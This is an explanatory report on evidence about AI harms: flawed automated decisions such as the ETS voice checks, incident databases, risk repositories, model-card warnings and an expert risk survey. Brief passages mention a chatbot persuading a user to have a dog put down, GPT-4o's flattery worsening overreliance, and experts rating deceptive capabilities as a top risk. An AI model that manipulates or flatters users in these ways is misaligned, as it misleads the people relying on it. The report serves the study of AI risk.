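Recipients had the best evidence that something was wrong, because they knew their hours had fallen even though their needs had not. But they had no way to get anyone to investigate. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using such systems offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision, since only people with enough resources can go to court. The reviewer needs access to the calculation, because someone who sees only the questionnaire and the resulting number of hours could easily approve a wrong result.

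### Voice checks that flagged 97% of recordings

Immigrants to Britain have to show that they know English, and one test they could take was the TOEIC, run by the international testing organisation ETS. Some candidates sent someone else to take it, so ETS used voice recognition to look for the same voice on several recordings. If the software flagged a recording, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared the test invalid.

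In three years of use, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers judged more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. ETS gave the list of invalid tests to the British government, which cancelled those test-takers' visas and began deporting them.

When software flags nearly every recording, a flag is almost no evidence of cheating. Suppose that impostors took 10 of every 100 tests and the software caught all 10. It would also have flagged 87 honest candidates, so the chance that a flagged recording came from an impostor would be 10 in 97, or 10.3%, compared with 10% before anyone ran the software. Whatever the true share of impostors, a flag could raise the probability of cheating by a factor of at most 1.03, so any real evidence had to come from the reviewers.

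Hoffmann thinks two biases probably influenced the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to regard a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring bias is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

Requiring two reviewers to agree also protects candidates less than it appears to. If each reviewer would wrongly condemn 30% of honest recordings and they judge independently, both will condemn only 9%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, both will condemn 30%. When both reviewers start from the same flag, the rate is likely to be somewhere between the two.

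Like Amsterdam's investigators, a reviewer who hears one recording at a time cannot see a pattern across thousands. Somebody at ETS needed to look at the overall results and ask whether it was plausible that 97% of candidates were suspect. ETS could also have mixed in recordings of people whose identity it had confirmed, to measure how often the software and the reviewers wrongly flagged them.

Better training will not always stop reviewers from deferring to an automated system, because some have good reasons to do so. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform their decisions. But many states require them to consult the program before prescribing certain drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore follow the score,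 and some patients in chronic pain struggle to get their medicine.

### Harm to people who never used the system

Voice recognition, risk scores and the Arkansas formula are older kinds of AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving newer systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar archive, AIAAIC. Two researchers recorded who was harmed, how, and which failures contributed.

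Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 incidents. Other incidents involved political manipulation or sexual images made without consent. In 26 incidents, AI-written material overwhelmed a place meant for human work, as when magazines received so many poor stories that they closed their online submission pages.

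Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, most of which harmed the person dealing directly with the system. Generative AI may therefore have shifted harm from users to bystanders. The comparison is not exact because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to sort the incidents, while Li and colleagues sorted theirs by hand.

Li and colleagues also assigned the failures to stages. Failures in use contributed to 301 incidents (60%), including 198 cases of malicious use. Failures in development and testing contributed to 118, failures in design to 112 and failures at release to only 9. Some incidents are counted under more than one stage.

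The researchers recorded the failures closest to the harm, so these figures don't show that users are the main problem. By that rule, a person who asked Grok to undress a stranger is a malicious user, although X and xAI could have prevented the picture at the design stage. The 301 incidents are those in which somebody's use of the system led directly to harm, but someone involved earlier might have stopped many of them. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind a sexual deepfake, for example, its makers had built it on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

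Sometimes either of two contributors could have prevented the harm. For example, when a lawyer submits a court ruling that a chatbot invented, the harm requires both the invention and the lawyer's failure to check that the ruling exists.

News reports rarely contain enough detail to prove what caused an incident, so Li and colleagues treat their results as correlations. They also assumed the worst when facts were missing. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the decision as wrong without knowing whether it was.

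Invented facts were the failure that most often harmed users themselves, so accuracy tests mainly protect the people who use a model. Protecting bystanders requires studying what users do with accurate and convincing output.

### Risks before and after deployment

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), maintained at MIT, collects 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them by cause and type of harm. For 1,480 of them, the researchers could record what causes the risk, whether anyone intends it and when it occurs. They classified 62% of these as occurring after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% either span both periods or have no stated time.

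The researchers recorded when a risk occurs, which is often long after its cause entered the system, as with the triage tool, so their results do not mean that most problems start after deployment. Some harm also occurs before deployment, as it did near the Memphis turbines and during the hacking tests of 2026. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to later risks could lead people to overlook threats from development itself.

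The percentages also reflect what authors have chosen to write about, not how often the risks occur. A risk listed in 30 frameworks can count 30 times. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. The total rose because people had published more lists, so the increase is not evidence that AI had become more dangerous. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are.

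The collection is better suited to finding gaps. On average, a framework covered 8 of the 24 types of risk, so a company that relies on a single framework will probably overlook some. Only 7% of frameworks covered risks from interactions between AI agents.

### What developers report

Developers who publish models on Hugging Face can describe them in a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 461,181 cards on the platform in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template text unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards with substantive risk sections make up about 2% of the total, and many of them repeat one another.

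One likely reason is that developers who adapt an existing model copy its card or leave the section empty. A buyer who reads a copied card may wrongly assume that its description of the original model still applies after fine-tuning.

Rao and colleagues compared the developers' warnings with an earlier edition of the MIT collection and with 869 recorded incidents. The table shows how much of each source concerned five types of risk:

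| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' warnings concerned two other types. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of warnings and 27% of incidents. Limited or unreliable performance and other safety failures made up 37% of warnings and 24% of incidents. The developers' concerns are reasonable, since these two types account for about half of the recorded incidents. But the counts include repeated text, so a warning on a widely copied card is counted many times.

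The pattern reflects what each group can see. A developer can measure how often a voice model mispronounces a word, but can't know who will use it to impersonate a relative. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. A text-to-video developer who warned only that a model "outputs realistic faces" identified the relevant ability but did not describe the danger. Rao and colleagues recommend describing, for every reported risk, the situation in which the harm might occur. A bank would know what to prepare for, for instance, if it were warned that criminals could use the model to fake a video call from a company director.

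Researchers and incident records differ most on social, economic and environmental harm. Researchers may worry about it too much, or the records may miss it. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation, because such harm develops slowly and is harder to trace to a cause.

### What news coverage leaves out

The way editors compile incident databases supports that explanation. An incident normally has to be a distinct event that somebody has reported. A fake video of a politician easily meets this condition, but exhaust from a gas turbine may harm people's lungs for years without producing a distinct event for a journalist to report. Only 2 of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied involved environmental harm, but this is not evidence that data centres do little damage.

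The database is also likely to miss problems inside companies, because developers have little reason to publicise what goes wrong during design and testing, and employees who use AI without permission have an incentive to hide it. Hoffmann adds that the database overrepresents incidents that attract attention or feature in current debates, so it may overstate how common misuse of generative AI is and understate integration harm.

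An incident count does not measure the number of victims, because a single entry may concern anything from one fake recording to a system like COMPAS, which scored more than 18,000 people in the two years that journalists examined.

Trends are equally hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the total for 2024. But the use of AI also grew, and if incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter. More journalists may also be looking for such stories. Entry dates can mislead too, because some incidents are logged long after they happen. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) notes that the roughly 100 incidents logged from August to October 2025 included some that had come to light late.

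Incident records are good evidence that a type of harm occurs, and often of how it occurs, but not of how common it is. A category may have no recorded incidents only because nobody was in a position to report them.

### Whom experts hold responsible

Expert surveys can cover harms that have not happened yet or that journalists miss. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

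The experts assessed the same 24 types of risk as the MIT collection, each rating only those they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

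| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

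The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. These chances cannot simply be added up, because one disaster might count under several of these risks.

The definition of catastrophe is also uneven, because the thresholds for deaths and money are equivalent only if a death counts the same as a loss of $100,000. An expert thinking of financial damage could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and note that specialists in a field tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some participants also volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The percentages are therefore better read as a measure of concern than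 as a forecast.

The survey and the incident records can differ and both be accurate, since a risk can be severe but rare. Overreliance on AI, which GPT-4o's flattery made worse, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for addressing it. They considered users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned the affected public only minimal to moderate responsibility, partly because it has little power over the systems.

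This division is normal in other fields. Airline passengers suffer when an aircraft fails, but engineers and regulators have to prevent it, and safety rules and liability give them reasons to do so. Saeri and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the losses itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Competition may also lead developers to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together.

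The experts' general ranking does not always identify who should act in a given case. In Arkansas, only the state agency and its supplier could correct the care hours, and no general-purpose model was involved. In Memphis, the company running the data centres controlled the turbines, yet the survey grouped providers of computing power with providers of data and rated that group's responsibility comparatively low. The survey also combined a contributor's duty to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm into one score, which hides differences between them. For example, a regulator may have a strong duty to act but no access to the model.

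In Hoffmann's evidence, many of the recorded harms came from systems built for a single purpose, so laws that focus on the most capable models would miss them.

### Gaps in rules and in shared information

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to match laws, policies and other governance documents to six stages of the life cycle, from planning to monitoring. The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, and less often with collecting and preparing data. The initiative argues for more attention to the data stage, where it would be possible to prevent some harm instead of reacting to it. The triage tool and Smart Check support this recommendation, since both had data faults that were hard to recognise later.

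But the number of mentions is a poor measure of a rule's strength. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates training data for high-risk systems, could achieve more than dozens of passing references. The last of the six stages is monitoring, so the mapping also does not show how well the documents cover the retirement of AI systems.

The World Internet Conference rated governments' preparations in 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available by the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for updating standards and for spotting signs of risk. Only around 40% had such arrangements for responding to emergencies and learning from them, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

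Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. For example, if OpenAI had shared the early signs its teams saw in May 2026, Anthropic might have searched its own test records two months sooner.

Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for data governance, supply-chain security and open-source AI, which the assessment groups into one indicator. About a quarter had stable arrangements for defining who is responsible for what. These gaps make it harder for a regulator to find and warn the users of products built on a model with an unwanted trait.

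The assessment's results do not represent the whole world, because 13 of the 24 countries have high incomes and only three belong to the two lowest income groups. Public information may also omit confidential reporting channels or make a system look more complete than it is. For example, the EU's incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems have no practical effect yet.

Hoffmann recommends making incident reports compulsory and including details of the AI system involved. With those details, investigators could have established whether the 48 unclear incidents came from tools built to do harm or from the misuse of ordinary ones. Compulsory reports would also make the records less dependent on what journalists find interesting. Slow harm such as air pollution would still need regular measurement, because there may never be a single incident to report.
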